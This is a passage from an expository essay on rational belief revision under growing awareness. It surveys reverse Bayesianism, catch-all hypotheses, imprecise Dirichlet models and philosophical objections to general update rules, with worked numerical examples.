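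Ghirardato also argued that as people's perception becomes finer, they come to resemble Savage's ideal chooser with one prior, provided that what they perceive is accurate enough, so the idea that discovery removes ambiguity is already in his work. Grant and colleagues add a limit on how ignorant the person is about the missing details. In the epidemic example, high and low compliance are each compatible with both success and failure. A fully pessimistic person in Ghirardato's model would therefore value the campaign at 0, while the coherent policy-maker values it at 9/26, because the trials give some evidence of how often it works.

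Both Mukerji and Ghirardato take the person's coarse picture of the world as given. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, instead infer that picture from how the person ranks menus of options to choose from later, and arrive at a version of the multiple-priors model. In their extreme example, an investor's whole theory of the market is that something will happen tomorrow. The investor is certain of this theory, but it is consistent with any probabilities for tomorrow's returns.

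### Telling the unforeseen from the ambiguous

If unawareness makes people behave as though they held a set of priors, their behaviour may not reveal whether they are unaware of something or unsure of some probabilities. Dekel and colleagues thought the distinction was hard to make precise, and complained that nobody had found an example for unforeseen possibilities comparable to Ellsberg's urn for ambiguity.

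Kochov (2009), in *A Model of Limited Foresight*, found a candidate by spreading payments over time. His example involves a series of coin tosses and a person who cares only about total winnings, not when they arrive. Action R pays $10 in period 2 if the first toss is heads, and $10 in period 3 if it is tails. Action L also pays $10 in total whatever happens, but its payments depend on later tosses as well. Anyone who foresees all the tosses and payments will value both actions at $10 whatever they believe about the coin, so ambiguity about its probabilities can't lower either value.

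Suppose the person treats R as equal to a sure $10 but values L at less. If they also treat every other pair of offsetting bets on the first toss as a sure payoff, Kochov concludes that they foresee that toss but not all the later ones. The discount on L may then disappear after the first toss, whichever way it lands. That would violate dynamic consistency, because the person would value L at $10 after either result but values it at less beforehand. Kochov proved that models combining dynamic consistency with consequentialism and stable tastes, such as Epstein and Schneider's, never produce such a discount. The published version, *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (2018), presents this separation of unforeseen events from ambiguous ones as its main contribution.

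The test separates the two, but it may also pick up other things. Someone who foresees every toss but doesn't work out that the payments cancel would also discount L. An experimenter would have to show that the person had missed a possibility, not just failed to add up the payments.

Kochov's distinction is awkward for Grant and colleagues, whose axioms make unawareness the only source of departures from expected utility. The 2019 draft of *Ambiguity and Awareness* applies the idea to an urn whose contents depend on two parameters, one of which the person has never considered. This may describe some urns, but it doesn't fit Ellsberg's. His subjects could write down all 61 possible mixes of black and yellow balls and still make the usual choices. The model can explain those choices only if the subjects are unaware of something else, perhaps about how somebody filled the urn, and nothing in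 their choices suggests this. It seems safer to treat unawareness as one source of ambiguity, and to expect discovery to remove only the ambiguity that unawareness causes.

### A prior that nobody holds yet

The policy-maker's original set is coherent only if it matches a prior over facts she hasn't thought of. Grant and colleagues argue that the evidence can produce this match even though she can't state that prior. Trials in countries with small households lead to one prior and trials in countries with large households lead to the other, whether or not anyone knows what distinguishes the countries. They compare this to statistical work with latent variables, which affect the data but haven't been measured. A statistician who hasn't thought of such a variable may find that two models fit and be left with a range of predictions. Once she suspects the variable exists, she can give it a probability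 and combine the models.

This works only if the evidence covers all the relevant conditions. Suppose every trial took place where households are small. The policy-maker would then give the campaign a probability of exactly 7/11 and choose it without perceiving any ambiguity. When she discovered household size, the probability would drop to 23/48, which was outside her old set. Before the discovery, she could not have known that her evidence left out places with larger households.

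Grant and colleagues point out that Karni and Vierø's theory also ties earlier beliefs to later ones, because the prior after a discovery determines the prior before it. But in that theory the old prior also fixes the new ratios between the probabilities of the old states. In the coherent model, the old set only restricts the new probability of success to between 9/26 and 7/11.

They claim that coherence is "in principle, testable". Once a person is aware of everything, an observer can elicit her full prior, work out which set she should have held at each earlier stage, and compare it with her choices at the time. Nobody can be sure that a person is aware of everything, but one prediction of the model can be tested without knowing this. A discovery that brings no other news should never widen the range for an old event, so people whose ranges widen after such a discovery aren't coherent.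 These tests can show whether people conform to the model, but not whether they should.

The epidemic example gives a reason to doubt that they ought to. Grant and colleagues say that the policy-maker knows her population well enough to state the probability of high compliance without ambiguity, but it is 3/11 under one of her priors and 9/13 under the other. Suppose she sets it at 1/2, its value in the merged prior, and takes only the success rates from the trials. The campaign's probability of success then ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. She still chooses quarantine before the discovery, and merging with a weight of 11/24 still gives 23/48. This set is incoherent under the model's definition, although she has only kept a probability she already knew.

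She also has to settle how much weight to put on the new fact. Grant and colleagues reply that she can measure household size in each trial and get the weight from the results, but only if the trials are representative, meaning that small households are as common in them as in her own population. Otherwise she has to guess, which is what they objected to when she considered weighting the trials by similarity. If she could say only that the weight lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the campaign's probability of success would range from about 0.38 to 0.49. Her set would be much narrower than before, but it would still contain more than one prior, and maxmin would still select quarantine.

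The model's largest gap is that it covers refinements but not expansions. Household size splits states already on the policy-maker's list. Discovering green balls is different, because averaging priors that all give "red or blue" a probability of 1 leaves nothing for green. Grant and colleagues set aside cases in which a person has implicitly assumed that something possible is false. Dekel and colleagues describe a model of such a case by Salvatore Modica, Aldo Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon, in which the person considering Haiti takes it for granted that there will be no revolution. That person expects a gain of 10 with no ambiguity. If they then think of a revolution and can't say how likely it is, the discovery widens their set of priors, as it does in Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's model.

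## Third view: leave room for the unknown from the start

On the third view, the mistake was to give "red or blue" a probability of 1 when you knew you might not have thought of everything. You should have kept some probability for "another colour". Philosophers call this kind of event a catch-all, because it covers whatever is not on the list. If you give red 0.4, blue 0.4 and the catch-all 0.2, then discovering green only splits the 0.2 between "green" and "some colour I still haven't thought of", and Bayes' rule can handle any evidence that follows. Discoveries would then need no special rule. But somebody has to choose the 0.2, and it is hard to say how evidence bears on an event that has no description.

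### A hypothesis with no content

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. In a careful kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and in a careless one 20%. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. The chance of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If she started with even odds, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result is very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, which prompts her to think of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always read positive.

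Contaminated strips would have made five positives certain. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and the inspector can work that out without testing another dish. But if "careful" and "careless" had shared all the probability, the new hypothesis would have started at 0 and stayed there.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the inspector also gives a catch-all some weight τ between 0 and 1, but never says how much. When she thinks of the strips, she takes their probability out of τ and leaves the rest to a smaller catch-all. She also leaves open x, the probability of her evidence if the catch-all is true. The probability of a listed hypothesis H after evidence E is then

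P(H | E) = (1 − τ)pL / ((1 − τ)M + τx),

where p is the probability H would have without a catch-all, L is the probability H gave to E, and M is the average of L over all the listed hypotheses, weighted by p. Nobody can calculate this without τ and x. But both drop out when she compares two listed hypotheses, so she can still say that "careless" is about three million times as probable as "careful".

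The philosopher John Earman worried that if each new theory takes its probability from a shrinking reserve, later theories will start with hardly any. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen if the reserve has no definite size. They accept that the inspector's probabilities are then conditional on the truth being on her list. She can ignore the catch-all in everyday work and use it only when a new hypothesis turns up.

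This is less helpful if she has to decide whether to close the restaurant. Leaving τ open means holding a set of priors with every τ between 0 and 1, and the lower probability of a careless kitchen in that set is 0. Fixing τ at 1% and leaving only x open doesn't help much either. After five positives, the probability of a careless kitchen can be anything from about 0.016, if the catch-all made the results certain, to almost 1, if it made them impossible. Even a catch-all with a small prior can end up with most of the probability when the evidence was improbable on all the listed hypotheses.

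*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another problem. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis is guaranteed to close in on it as evidence accumulates, but someone who follows Wenmackers and Romeijn can lose this guarantee if they keep adding false hypotheses, each made to fit the data so far. The paper proposes treating a new hypothesis as if it had given the old data the same probability that the person gave them at the time. The inspector had given five positives a probability of about 0.00016, so the contamination hypothesis would be assigned that figure instead of 1, and she would need fresh tests to confirm her suspicion. This guards against hypotheses tailored to the data, but it also stops old evidence from supporting a new hypothesis, which is what the example was meant to explain.

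### Can a catch-all have a probability?

Many philosophers, including Wesley Salmon and Richard Bradley, think nobody has a basis for giving a catch-all a definite probability. We judge a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, and we can't do that without knowing what the hypothesis says.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing its content. Suppose you receive a wrapped book and the only kinds you can think of are novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it to you loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think it is probably neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has a similar reason to expect that the true theory is not among today's candidates. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to judge. If your friend has never mentioned novels or poetry, you may have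 no idea which of the two is more likely.

De Canson also argues that the space of possibilities already contains a catch-all, so nobody needs to add one to prepare for surprises. On the standard Bayesian reading, the whole space stands for what is necessarily true, and that doesn't grow when someone hears of a new kind of book. Anyone who can think "a novel" and "poetry" can also think "neither". When they first hear of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poetry" splits when they learn that poems can be in prose. So even discoveries that look like expansions are refinements. This also removes the problem of translating old events into the new space, since "blue" and "not red" were never the same event.

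This argument puts the catch-all on the list but doesn't give it a positive probability. Someone who was certain that the ball was red or blue gave "neither" a probability of 0, and splitting 0 leaves nothing for green. Her examples are also more convincing about the catch-all's prior probability than about its likelihoods, the probabilities it gives to evidence. You may be able to judge from your friend's tastes how likely an unfamiliar kind of book is, but not how heavy such a book would be, and you would need to know that to learn anything from weighing the parcel.

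Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, concludes that a catch-all should have neither a prior nor a likelihood, and that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail. De Canson mentions another option, giving the catch-all an imprecise probability. She doesn't develop it, but finds it curious that several critics of catch-alls elsewhere recommend sets of priors when the evidence doesn't justify a single number.

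### Bounds on what unforeseen evidence can do

Piermont's rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, extends the old prior to the new events and then conditions. Suppose you give "another colour" a probability of 0.2, and red and blue 0.4 each. If you merely become aware of green, only the first step applies, and red and blue both stay at 0.4. Under the first view, "red or blue" had a probability of 1, so both would have had to fall.

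If the discovery also brings evidence, the new beliefs depend on how you extended the old prior, but only within limits. Let P be the old prior and P′ the new one. Let E be an old event that the evidence leaves wholly intact, and F any old event. As long as the evidence was not something you had already ruled out, Piermont proves that with finitely many states the rule amounts to two requirements:

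- If P(F) = 0, then P′(F) = 0.
- P(E) · P′(F) ≤ P′(E) · P(F).

Under the second, an intact event can't become less probable relative to any other event. If the other event, F, is also intact, this applies in both directions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

For example, if you read that the maker once produced green and yellow balls as well but destroyed all the yellow ones, you can rule out part of "another colour" but no part of red or blue. So red and blue must still be equally probable, each somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, and "another colour" must be between 0 and 0.2. These limits disappear if the evidence rules out part of every old event, as the mark on the ball did.

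Piermont also considers a series of discoveries. If each step follows his rule, and no step brings evidence the person had thought impossible, then one prior on the final, richest space produces all the person's beliefs along the way by conditioning. An observer could describe the whole history as if the person had left room for everything from the start. But nobody could write that prior down before the last discovery, so it can't guide the person until then.

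### When one discovery suggests there are more to come

Karni and Vierø put the catch-all among the consequences of acts, as "none of the above". In their example, a patient can take an old medicine or a new one, and each may succeed, fail or do something nobody has foreseen. That makes nine states, one for each pair of outcomes, and the patient can fully describe only four of them. To infer the patient's beliefs from choices, Karni and Vierø need bets that somebody can settle. A bet can't pay "whatever unknown thing turns up" if nothing unknown turns up, so they allow that prize only in the five states where something does.

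Karni and Vierø use preferences among such bets to derive both a probability and a utility for the unknown. The utility is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it. Suppose the old medicine works with probability 0.70 and otherwise fails. The new one works with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.15 and does something unforeseen with probability 0.10. If success has utility 1, failure 0 and the unknown −1, the new medicine has an expected utility of 0.65 and the old one 0.70. The patient therefore takes the old medicine, even though they would rather bet on the new one working than on the old one working. Karni and Vierø say this combination of choices would show that the patient is aware of being unaware of something.

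After a discovery, the fully described old states keep their probability ratios to one another, as in the first view. So do the events that correspond to the old states involving "none of the above". But the balance between the two groups can change. Exploring the Earth left fewer places to discover, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions and showed scientists how much they still didn't know. Karni and Vierø's theory allows the probability of further surprises to fall, stay the same or rise. In the urn, discovering green could have any of these effects:

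| | Before | Less left to find | As much left to find | More left to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Green | not listed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Another colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only the "less left to find" column splits the old 0.2. In the other two, green and "another colour" together have more than 0.2, so the discovery has changed how much room there is for the unknown. That may be reasonable, since an urn with one unexpected colour could well have more. A Bayesian could say this is ordinary learning. To show it, they would need a prior about how often new things turn up, which some statistical models provide.

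### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley published in 1996, builds on a common way of choosing a prior for the proportions of colours in an urn. You pretend to have made s draws before the real ones, and assume that a share t of these imaginary draws were red. If n of your N real draws were red, the probability that the next ball is red is

(n + st) / (N + s).

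A precise Bayesian picks a single value for t. Walley fixes s but lets t take every value between 0 and 1, which produces a set of priors. The probability of red then ranges from n/(N + s), if none of the imaginary draws were red, to (n + s)/(N + s), if they all were.

Before any real draws, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the set is vacuous about the next ball. Unlike the vacuous sets that never learn, this one does, because no prior in it carries more weight than s draws. The set is also not vacuous about everything. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) notes that the expected value of the product of two colours' proportions is always below 1/4. With s = 2, the probability of drawing red and then blue is at most 1/6, though it would be 1/4 in an urn known to be half red and half blue. The set can learn because it leaves out priors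 that are already certain what the urn contains.

Walley wanted inferences that do not depend on how one lists the outcomes. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, repeats his example of a closed bag of marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and asks how likely red is on a future draw. A uniform prior amounts to adding one imaginary draw for each colour on the list. If the list is blue, green and red, the probability of red is 2/9. With "red" and "not red" it is 1/4, and with ten colours it is 1/8. With s = 2, Walley's interval is 1/8 to 3/8 whatever the list, because the formula uses only the number of reds, the number of draws and s. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) also criticises treating all the listed outcomes alike, as a uniform prior does.

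*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains why leaving room for the unknown requires a set of priors. Someone who knows nothing about the possible outcomes should treat them alike, and the probability of an event should not depend on which list of outcomes it appears in. A single precise prior can't meet both requirements. If the outcomes are colours, for example, treating them alike gives red a probability of 1/2 on a list of two and 1/3 on a list of three. A set of priors can meet both by giving each colour a probability interval from 0 to 1.

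Since adding a colour to the list doesn't affect the others, a newly discovered colour causes no trouble. Suppose you have drawn four red balls and four blue ones, s is 2, and the ninth ball is green:

| Next ball | After 4 red and 4 blue | After the green ball |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4/11 to 6/11 |
| Blue | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4/11 to 6/11 |
| Green | 0 to 0.2 | 1/11 to 3/11 |
| Any colour not yet seen | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 2/11 |

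The interval of 0 to 0.2 already applied to any colour you hadn't seen, so you didn't have to think of green beforehand.

The model also resolves questions that the first view left open. The ratio of red to blue ranges from 2/3 to 3/2 both before and after the green ball appears, so the old ratios are preserved without an axiom requiring this. Green's probability has a definite range. We also know which values can occur together, because each imaginary draw has only one colour, so red can reach 6/11 only if green is at 1/11.

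### A state space that grows

*Learning under unawareness*, by Simon Grant, Idione Meneghel and Rabee Tourky, extends this approach to people who discover new actions as well as new outcomes. It uses the Dirichlet process, which generalizes the Dirichlet prior to any space of outcomes, including infinite ones. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) had already built a similar set of priors, in which every event starts with a probability interval from 0 to 1 and the effect of this initial ignorance fades as data come in.

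In Grant, Meneghel and Tourky's model, a state specifies what each known action would lead to, and one of the possible outcomes is a placeholder for anything not yet seen. When a new action or outcome appears, some of the old states split. The person then applies Piermont's two steps to the whole set of priors, first extending each prior to the new states in every way that preserves the old probabilities, and then updating on the latest observation.

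Suppose a laboratory tests every drug it knows on a sample of the same bacteria each week, and s is 2. In eight weeks, drug A works six times, so the probability that it works next time is between 0.6 and 0.8. In the ninth week the laboratory also gets drug B, and both drugs work. The interval for A is now 7/11 to 9/11. The interval for B is 1/11 to 1, because nobody knows what B would have done in the first eight weeks and the model allows for anything from eight failures to eight successes. B's interval is five times as wide as A's, and it still is after a hundred weeks, but by then the widths have shrunk to about 0.10 and 0.02.

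Grant, Meneghel and Tourky conclude that people see newly discovered events as more ambiguous than old ones. In their model this is true of new actions but not of new outcomes. The green ball's interval is 2/11 wide, the same as red's, because you know the colour of every ball you drew before it. The interval for B may also be too wide. If the laboratory counted only the week it tested B, Walley's formula would give 1/3 to 1. The lower bound falls to 1/11 only if you take seriously the possibility that B would have failed eight times in a row before working the first time anyone tried it.

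The model follows from five axioms about how people expect to revise their beliefs. Under one of them, the weight a person expects to give a newly discovered state depends only on how long they have been observing, regardless of whether they have discovered new things every week or none for years.

### Sampling new species

A naturalist who keeps catching unknown species has reason to expect more of them, and statisticians have long had models for this. They had difficulty deciding which beliefs to start from. The statistician Sandy Zabell, quoted by Karni and Vierø, pointed out that coherence with earlier beliefs does not help when "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with".

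The solution is to form beliefs about patterns of repetition instead of about particular species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers someone who can't name a single species in advance. They can still ask how likely it is that the third animal will belong to the same species as the first, or to one they haven't seen. Suppose the order of the catches carries no information. Suppose too that the chance of a new species depends only on the number of catches N and the number of species seen so far, k, and that the chance of a known species depends only on N and how often it has turned up, n. Zabell showed that the probabilities then take this form:

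- new species: (θ + αk) / (N + θ)
- species seen n times: (n − α) / (N + θ)

A higher θ makes novelty more likely at the start, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) determines how much past discoveries raise the chance of new ones. Schipper derives the rule from axioms about choice, so an experimenter could infer a person's θ and α from their bets. Each choice of θ and α gives a single prior, not a set of priors.

Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule is the case with α = 0 and θ = 1. After four red and four blue balls, it gives a new colour a probability of 1/9, which falls to 1/10 once a green ball appears. If α is 1/2 and θ is still 1, the green ball raises the probability of another new colour from 2/9 to 1/4. Rules of this form can therefore represent either the feeling that a discovery leaves less to find or the feeling that there is more to find. In both cases red and blue remain equally probable. Schipper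 shows that every rule of this form preserves the ratios between the probabilities of known species when a new one turns up, although some other priors over patterns do not.

Walley's model can't take into account how many different colours you have seen, even when their variety suggests that there are more to find. If you draw eight balls of eight different colours, the model with s = 2 gives a probability of at most 0.2 that the ninth has yet another colour, the same as if all eight had been red. The rule with α = 1/2 and θ = 1 gives 5/9, which seems much more sensible. Walley's model is attractive because its inferences don't depend on how the possibilities are listed, but this also prevents it from using the number of colours, which depends on whether you count scarlet and crimson as one or two. This caution makes sense for shades of red, but less so for species, where biologists have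 reasons for drawing the lines where they do.

One could combine the two approaches by holding a set of species-sampling priors. If α runs from 0 to 1/2 and θ from 1 to 2, the probability of a new colour ranges from 0.11 to 0.30 after four red and four blue balls, and from 0.10 to 0.32 after the green ball. In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin instead assume nothing about the number of categories and define each one only when someone observes it. They also distinguish new categories that someone could have described in advance from those that nobody could have.

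### What the counts leave open

Walley's model still needs a value for s. Walley suggested something between 1 and 2, and the choice can change a decision. After four red and four blue balls, a maxmin chooser values a ticket that pays 1 on red at 4/9 if s is 1 and at 4/10 if s is 2. The chooser would therefore turn down a certain 0.42 in place of the ticket if s is 1, but accept it if s is 2. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that s = 2 is a very poor choice for some engineering problems. When a type of failure had not yet occurred, its probability in the model moved much too close to zero, although the engineers had good information from other sources about how often to expect it.

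The evidence doesn't determine s, just as it doesn't determine the range for green under the first view. But s is a single number that applies to every event, and it matters less as data accumulate. After a thousand draws, the interval for any colour is about 0.001 wide with s = 1 and 0.002 with s = 2. This is an advantage when that many draws are available.

All these counting models also assume that the order of observations carries no information. They treat four red balls followed by four blue ones the same as four of each in alternation, though the first sequence might make you suspect that someone had switched urns. The assumption is especially doubtful for discoveries. An expedition that found all its new species in the first week has probably seen most of what there is, while one that found them all in the last week probably hasn't. If their totals are the same, the species-sampling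 rule gives both expeditions the same chance of finding another new species.

A bigger problem is that many discoveries don't come from sampling. Earman, whom de Canson quotes, lists conversations with friends, idle speculation and dreams among the sources of new possibilities. If you read about green balls in the catalogue but haven't drawn one, Walley's model still puts green between 0 and 0.2, the same range as purple, which the catalogue never mentions. If you think green is now more likely than purple, you have to add that to the model yourself. You could require at least one of the two imaginary draws to be green, which would put green between 0.1 and 0.2 and red between 0.4 and 0.5. But the eight balls you drew give you no reason to set that minimum at one imaginary draw rather than half of one.

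Sometimes a new idea also changes which observations can be counted. Before the inspector thought of contaminated strips, she had seen five infected dishes out of five, and with s = 2 the probability that the next dish was infected was at least 5/7. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that afterwards she has only five dishes that appeared to be infected. She may therefore have no reliable observations to put into the formula.

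## Fourth view: no general rule exists

A general rule would take a person's old beliefs and a description of a new possibility they have discovered, and return the beliefs they should now have. Several philosophers doubt that any such rule exists. Some argue only that no formula gives the right answer in every case, while others think rationality often leaves people free to choose their new beliefs. These claims need different arguments and have very different consequences for someone who holds a set of priors.

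### Two discoveries with the same form

Mahtani asks you to imagine staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and you give a probability of 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob. You also give 0.5 to "A tenant is singing", because Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

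In her other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side of these coins always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some ten pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

The table shows how Mahtani thinks your probabilities should change. She leaves open how much probability the new possibility should get, and 0.2 is just an example.

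| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | not listed | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stonehenge | not listed | 0.2 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, and "a tenant" becomes more likely than the landlord. In the coin example, heads and tails stay equally likely, and "lion" becomes less likely than heads.

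The most general form of reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two old events. "Bob" and "a tenant" started out equally probable, so they would have to stay equally probable, and another tenant would get probability 0. The result is the same if the rule covers only mutually exclusive events. The landlord and "a tenant" would both stay at 0.5, and Bob would have to match the landlord, so another tenant would again get 0.

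Steele and Stefánsson proposed a more promising restriction. The ratio between two old events has to stay the same only if the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison. It is irrelevant when both events are incompatible with the new possibility, or when that possibility, if true, would not change their ratio. They didn't design this restriction for cases like Mahtani's, but it works in the flat example. The landlord and Bob are both incompatible with another tenant, so they stay equal, while "a tenant" can become more probable relative to the landlord. The restriction fails in the coin example. Heads and "lion" are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they would have to stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6, although you have learned only about an engraving.

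Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can fix the rule, because the two cases have the same form but need opposite answers. She also rejects the proposal to first give the new possibility a probability of 0, which keeps every ratio, and then raise it. Conditioning can't raise a probability of 0, so the second step would need a separate rule.

Her argument works only if each case has a right answer, because the coin wouldn't be a counterexample if you were free to make tails more likely than heads. So the two cases show that the form of your old beliefs doesn't determine how you should respond, but they don't show that you may respond however you like.

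### Discoveries that bear on the old possibilities

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe discoveries that are themselves evidence about the old possibilities. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. After Einstein proposed it and they accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed.

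In a more everyday case, your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of that, and the new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to their being just good friends.

In their third case, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that its language could be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you had given each genre a probability of 0.5. If you now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3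 = 0.62. The discovery changed the ratio between the genres' probabilities even though it only split the old states.

Someone might object that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for this inference but couldn't make it, because you hadn't considered that a film's language can make the film easy or difficult.

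They then test a weaker principle, which they call Awareness Rigidity. Let T be the event in the new space that corresponds to the whole of the old list. The principle requires

P′(A | T) = P(A)

for every old event A. If you discover that the film could also be a drama, T is "thriller or comedy". But when a discovery only splits old states, T covers the whole new space, so no old probability may change, and the case of the easy film counts against the principle. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it holds when a discovery adds new states.

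Their explanation is that a discovery replaces the whole space of possibilities. In their model, a possibility assigns true or false to each basic proposition the person is aware of. Once you become aware of language difficulty, two longer descriptions replace "French thriller", and none of the new possibilities is identical to an old one. They conclude that there is no clear distinction between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it doesn't, so the advice to change only what the discovery affects has no general meaning. Halpern and Piermont also allow a person's "entire (subjective) view" to change with awareness. Stefansson, in *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, summarises the result as "hardly any general rationality constraints" on responses to a discovery, although he thinks rationality does constrain how people may expect to respond to discoveries they anticipate.

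The examples are more convincing than this explanation. In the model, becoming aware of any proposition replaces every possibility. Realising that the cinema's seats might be blue would therefore replace all your old possibilities, but it would give you no reason to revise your beliefs about thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the old ratios should survive irrelevant discoveries like this. The connection between easy language and thrillers is what changes your mind about the film. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson (2024) also argues that tying the space of possibilities to what a person is aware of creates "insurmountable difficulties". She would tie it to what she calls the person's subjective modality, roughly what is possible from their point of view.

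### Translating the old beliefs first

Bradley defended the general ratio rule in an earlier book, but in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022) he calls Mahtani's objection "completely sound". He thinks an idea of Joe Roussos's can rescue the rule. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) divides the response to a discovery into two stages. You first revise what you are aware of, which includes deciding which new event corresponds to each old one. You then extend your beliefs by applying the ratio rule to the corresponding events.

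In the flat example, your old list of possibilities had two entries, the landlord and "Bob, the tenant". If the second entry becomes "Bob", the landlord and Bob remain equally likely, and both lose some probability to another tenant. In the coin example, the old entry "tails, the lion" becomes "tails". Heads and tails therefore stay at 0.5, and the probability of Stonehenge is taken from the lion's. Mahtani's contradiction came from using both ways of translating the old entries at once.

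This handles both of her cases, but someone has to choose the translation. Roussos recommends a conservative choice, which keeps earlier reasoning about how the possibilities fit together unless the discovery has disturbed it. Bradley says the rule still needs a fuller account of the grounds for choosing one translation over another.

A small change to Mahtani's story shows why these grounds can't be purely formal. Suppose you had given the landlord 0.5 because Bob once told you that the landlord takes half the showers. When you think of another tenant, the landlord's probability should stay at 0.5, and the two tenants should share the rest. The flat case now works like the coin case, although your old probabilities were the same as in the original story. The right translation depends on why you had those probabilities, and a probability measure doesn't include those reasons.

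Mahtani looks for the missing information in attitudes you already had towards possibilities you weren't consciously considering. Suppose the singer shouts, "Bob and I are your tenants". You might be only mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the flat looks like communal accommodation, but you would be astonished if you had stayed there many times and nobody had ever mentioned another tenant. She thinks this difference shows that you already had some attitude towards the possibility, perhaps even a probability. If you did have a probability, ordinary conditioning could explain how you respond to new evidence.

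Bradley answers that a disposition doesn't justify a belief. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name starts with "q", but that wouldn't make 0.5 the right probability that quetzals can fly. He seems right, but Mahtani's example still contains a justification, because your many visits to the flat are evidence against another tenant whether or not you had thought about one. You can use that evidence once you think of the possibility, although no formula specifies how much weight to give it.

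### Letting the ratios change afterwards

Choosing a translation doesn't help with the film, because "thriller" clearly means the same thing before and after you think about language. For cases like this, Bradley separates the discovery from later inferences. Suppose you have estimated the chances of two horses, Speedy and Steady, and then hear that a third horse, about which you know nothing, is also running. Bradley thinks the ratio of Speedy's chances to Steady's should stay the same, because you shouldn't revise a belief without a reason, and merely hearing of another horse gives you no reason to favour either one. (If the number of runners affects how they perform, you have also received new information.) He accepts that a discovery can prompt inquiry or inference that changes the old ratios, but wants to model this as a separate step, "downstream" of the discovery.

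Steele and Stefánsson reject this two-step account as ad hoc, because they think the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning that is hard to justify. Whether this objection is fair depends on the case. Special relativity fits Bradley's account well, since physicists changed their minds about light after accepting the theory, not just hearing of it, and based the change on arguments and experiments.

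In the surprise party example, you learn nothing more about your partner, but we can still say where the inference comes from. Suppose your odds of an affair against friendship were 1 to 50 before you saw the visit. You thought such a visit was 200 times as likely in an affair as in a friendship, so seeing it moved the odds to 4 to 1. Once you realise that friends sometimes meet secretly to plan parties, you think the visit is only 25 times as likely in an affair, so the odds become 1 to 2. This second step isn't spontaneous, because it comes from seeing that friendship explains the visit better than you thought. Your odds from before the visit stay the same. The film example is similar, since you use what you already knew about the owner and about thrillers.

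Bradley's reply can therefore cover all three cases, but it makes the ratio rule much less useful, because the rule then applies only after you think of the party and before you have thought it through. To decide whether to confront your partner, you need to know what to believe once you have thought it through, and the rule doesn't determine that. Romanovskiy is more optimistic. He accepts that the rule has exceptions but argues that it can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. This seems reasonable if the procedure also includes reconsidering old evidence, though that step then requires most of the difficult judgments.

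### Applying the arguments for conditioning

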